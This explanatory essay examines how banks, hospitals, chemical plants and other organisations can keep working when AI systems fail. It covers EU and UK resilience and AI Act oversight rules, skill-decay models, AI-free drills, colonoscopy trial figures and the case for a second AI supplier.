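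Suppose a bank uses AI to review suspicious payments and decides that customers can wait at most two days for a decision. It has to test whether it could meet that limit if the AI failed. The duty concerns the service, so the bank can choose how to pass. It could switch to another supplier's model, return to an older program with fixed rules, or have staff review the payments.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) states that the rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Their transitional period ended in 2025. The EU's equivalent, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their systems and control their dependence on suppliers.

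DORA also requires a tested exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects similar plans for important outsourcing. These plans would help a firm whose AI supplier went bankrupt or withdrew a model. But a plan may move the work to another company's AI, which doesn't help if both AI systems become unavailable.

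Individual firms also cannot see how many others rely on the same supplier. The British Treasury can therefore designate *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. Regulators can then supervise them directly. Shelby reported in July 2026 that commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated.

Outside finance, the EU directive that covered Ireland's health service during the 2021 cyberattack required operators of essential services to limit the effects of incidents and keep services going. Its 2022 successor, NIS2, specifically lists business continuity, backups and crisis management. Neither sets a standard for how well staff must be able to work without computers.

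### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, decide not to use its output, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

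Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check that they could manage without it. An overseer may have the authority to reject an AI system's diagnosis but be unable to make a better one.

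*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that supply AI and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause automation bias. For example, a doctor with five minutes per patient may accept whatever the system suggests, even if they understand the bias.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline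 *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

A European bank must already be able to withstand the loss of an AI system that assesses loans, but the Act's oversight duties will not apply to that system for another year.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, argues that firms often treat AI oversight and outage planning as separate problems. One team checks whether an AI system is fair and accurate, another plans for outages, and the two rarely share a list of systems. A firm can therefore approve an AI system without asking how it would manage if the system became unavailable.

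The paper proposes five steps:

1. List every AI system that each important service uses, including those hidden inside purchased software.
2. Rate how critical each one is and how easily the firm could replace it.
3. Set limits on wrong answers as well as on downtime.
4. Provide a fallback, with staff who are competent to run it, and exercise it regularly.
5. Add up how much the firm depends on each AI supplier across all its services.

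The third step deals with failures that an outage plan would miss. Suppose a lender starts serving a new group of customers, and its AI system misjudges their ability to repay. The system still answers every application on time, so it never breaches a limit on hours of downtime. The firm would need to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure, and check samples of the decisions.

Shelby's central claim, made in the fourth step, is that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". If a firm has closed its manual process or let it deteriorate, the fallback does not exist in practice, even if the firm's records list it. Irish hospitals that had continuity plans but had not held drills for a long computer failure had much the same problem in 2021.

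In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses a chatbot for customer queries but still has a contact centre that could handle them all. The danger is that managers will gradually cut the centre's staff because the chatbot works well. In another, a firm has replaced its fixed rules for monitoring payments with AI and deleted the rules, so it has no other way to do the work. Shelby suggests that it might maintain a set of rules as a backup.

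The framework is sensible but rather loose. Shelby acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative, and there are no measured thresholds or guidance on how much practice staff need to stay competent. The framework also puts a critical system with a manual fallback in the same category as one that the firm could replace with another company's AI. These deserve separate ratings, because only a firm with the manual fallback could keep working if all AI became unavailable.

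### Setting a minimum level of skill

Gan and Gan address that question with a mathematical model of an organisation in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors. The organisation chooses how much practice to pay for by weighing its cost against the expected harm from missed errors. This table shows the simulated results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

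| Accuracy of the checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| High | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether and is least prepared when the checker fails. This can still be reasonable, because the checker prevents enough errors while it works to lower total expected costs. Requiring staff to find at least half the errors during any outage would add about 15 per cent to those costs. The requirement would add nothing with the two weaker checkers, because staff would already meet it.

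A promise to retrain staff after a failure doesn't meet a requirement to keep the capacity to work without AI. If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to work, they must start with about 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³) to still have enough just before the training takes effect.

The figures depend on invented costs and rates, but managers could measure the real values. They could plant known errors in otherwise correct work, test staff with and without the AI, and repeat the test after some months. They would also have to count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 cases containing errors and 100 without would detect a large shortfall in skill, but not a small loss between two tests.

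US nuclear regulators already require both practice and testing. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and pass an operating test every year. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. The shift requirement is more demanding than the recent-experience rule for airline pilots, but it still specifies hours instead of measured skill.

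### Seventy-two hours without AI

Unlike planted errors, a drill can also test staffing, supplies and authority. One proposal is that chemical plants should prove they can run for 72 hours without AI within agreed safety and quality limits. AI mostly advises operators or adjusts settings at such plants, but in 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a plant for 35 days.

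Chemical plants have separate safety systems that can shut equipment down within seconds, so the plants can stop safely without AI, just as air traffic controllers could keep aircraft on the ground. But the 72-hour test would require the plants to keep producing.

Managers would first decide what should trigger the switch to manual control, such as faulty sensors or unstable settings. The operator on duty could order the switch without waiting for an AI specialist. Managers would also set a deadline, perhaps 30 minutes, for operators to bring the equipment under stable control. When the AI was brought back into use, it would at first only make suggestions, which operators would compare with their own decisions while they kept running the plant.

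A three-day test would be harder than a one-hour exercise because it would include night shifts and give staff time to get tired. But a plant could pass by scheduling its best operators, unless an inspector chose the date. The test would also show little about how the plant would cope with a longer outage, such as the Irish health service's in 2021. A plant that might lose its AI for months would need a longer drill, or at least evidence that it could find enough staff.

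### A reserve of human skills

*Position*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people will lose skills they delegate to AI while AI also learns to do things that no human can. To keep people in control of critical systems, it proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve, which would maintain selected technical skills. The paper offers the reserve as a direction for research and identifies threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development as subjects for further study.

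A country would have to use threat modelling to decide which skills to keep. The best candidates seem to be essential skills that it would need within hours and could not teach quickly, such as restarting a power grid. Skills that people could relearn within a tolerable delay would be a lower priority. Where AI does work that no human could do before, the reserve could at most train people to notice faults or stop the system safely.

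Gan and Gan's tests could help with measurement. The reserve would need to keep recruiting and testing people rather than rely only on a list of retired experts. Their skills fade and they eventually die, as happened with the Navigation Foundation's celestial navigators.

The hardest policy question is probably who should pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for public funding of "flight simulators for work", in which experts would practise handling simulated crises. Governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence. A law could instead require every firm in an industry to maintain its own staff's skills, much as Sweden requires food shops and pharmacies to accept cash. Public money seems fairer for a skill that benefits many industries, since no single firm has enough reason to pay for it.

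### What practice costs patients

Practising colonoscopy without AI to maintain skill may mean missing more adenomas, and this loss can be estimated. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, studied 795 patients at four Danish centres that alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without it. Doctors and nurses found at least one adenoma in 59.1 per cent of patients when they used AI and 46.6 per cent when they did not.

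If, for practice, a clinic did 20 per cent of its examinations without AI, it would find adenomas in about 2.5 fewer patients per 100 overall (0.2 × 12.5), or about 125 fewer patients a year in a clinic that does 5,000 examinations.

The cost is lower with other estimates of how much AI helps.

| Evidence | Gain from AI, in percentage points | Fewer patients with a find, per 100, if 20% of examinations are without AI |
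| --- | --- | --- |
| Danish trial | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Pooled results of 44 randomised trials | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| US veterans' hospitals, allowing for the change at hospitals without AI | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Experienced doctors in Norway | None | About 0 |

The Danish figure may be too high because more of the patients examined with AI were returning after having polyps removed (22 per cent, against 14 per cent of the others), and such patients may have been more likely to have another. Nearly all the extra adenomas were 5 millimetres or smaller, so missing them would probably do less harm than readers might expect from the numbers.

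Practising without AI may lower detection even among experts in some places. The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, and experienced staff in Denmark found adenomas in 59.9 per cent of patients when using AI and 47.3 per cent without it. Practice lowers detection least where AI adds least, but clinics there would also lose least if the AI failed.

The benefit of practising without AI is much less certain than the loss in detection. Suppose that doing a fifth of examinations without AI would completely prevent the fall of 6 percentage points found in the Polish study. During an outage, the clinic would find adenomas in 6 more patients per 100 than if it had not practised. While the AI worked, it would find them in 2.5 fewer. The gain would exceed the loss only if the AI were unavailable for more than 29 per cent of examinations (2.5 ÷ 8.5). With the American estimate,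 the threshold is still 14 per cent.

Even this assumes that doing one examination in five without AI is enough practice. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they were doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. In the model by Park and colleagues, people who did a fifth of their tasks unaided still lost most of their skill.

On these figures, clinics should not routinely switch off a helpful AI system just to prepare for rare outages, especially since they can postpone many colonoscopies. The case for practicing without AI is stronger for beginners, who may otherwise never learn the skill, and for work that cannot wait. Staff also need enough skill to notice when a working AI system makes mistakes.

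### Cheaper ways to practise

To practice without putting patients at risk, endoscopists could look for growths in recorded examinations, with the AI's boxes hidden, and compare their answers with the confirmed results. They would not practice steering the camera, but they still do that themselves when using AI. Gan and Gan cite evidence that simulation with deliberate practice has taught some medical skills better than traditional clinical training. However, simulated cases may be easier or more familiar than those in a real failure, as seems to have been true of airline pilots' training.

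When office staff record their own answer before seeing the AI's, the work takes somewhat longer, but clients still benefit from both answers. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends this practice for training and suggests periodic tasks without AI to show whether newer staff are learning or only appear to be.

Managers could also rotate small groups through AI-free work. The Danish centres showed that alternating two weeks with AI and two weeks without it is workable, and their examinations took about 30 minutes either way. Two-week blocks also make it harder to put off difficult cases until AI is available again. In simulations of factory staffing, *SkillChain-Gym* (2026) found that giving workers a little training in several jobs could protect well against unexpected disruptions and absences. But training took workers away from production, and no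 single approach was best in every scenario. The simulations did not model people losing skills through AI use.

A small group of specialists would be cheaper still. If 5 of an office's 100 employees worked without AI, those 5 would get plenty of practice, and the other 95 could use it all the time. During a long outage the specialists could teach their colleagues, as experienced staff did in Irish hospitals, but in the first days they could handle only a small part of the work. Liu and colleagues warn that a team is fragile if every hard case goes to the same specialist, so the office would need several and would have to replace those who left.

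### A second AI supplier as the backup

Many managers would rather pay for a second AI supplier than for practice in working without AI. If the firm has already connected and tested another company's model, that model can take over the full workload within a day, which a few specialists cannot do. A second supplier would have helped Anthropic's customers during the withdrawal of June 2026.

A second AI supplier is much less useful if both suppliers can fail for the same reason. Suppose each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a data centre that both use, they will be down together about 0.11 per cent of the time, or nearly ten hours a year. A government order to stop using AI could make both unavailable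 for much longer.

Two models can also make the same mistakes, particularly if they rely on the same faulty information. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to check AI could spread these errors through the economy once people can no longer check for themselves. If the models disagree, someone still has to decide which is right.

A second AI supplier is still the better first purchase for most firms, since losing one supplier seems much more likely than losing them all. Gan and Gan accept that a good second checker, or the ability to delay decisions safely, can eliminate the need for human skill. Firms that cannot delay their work should also keep enough practised people to handle the most urgent cases if both suppliers fail. This may take far fewer people than replacing the AI completely.
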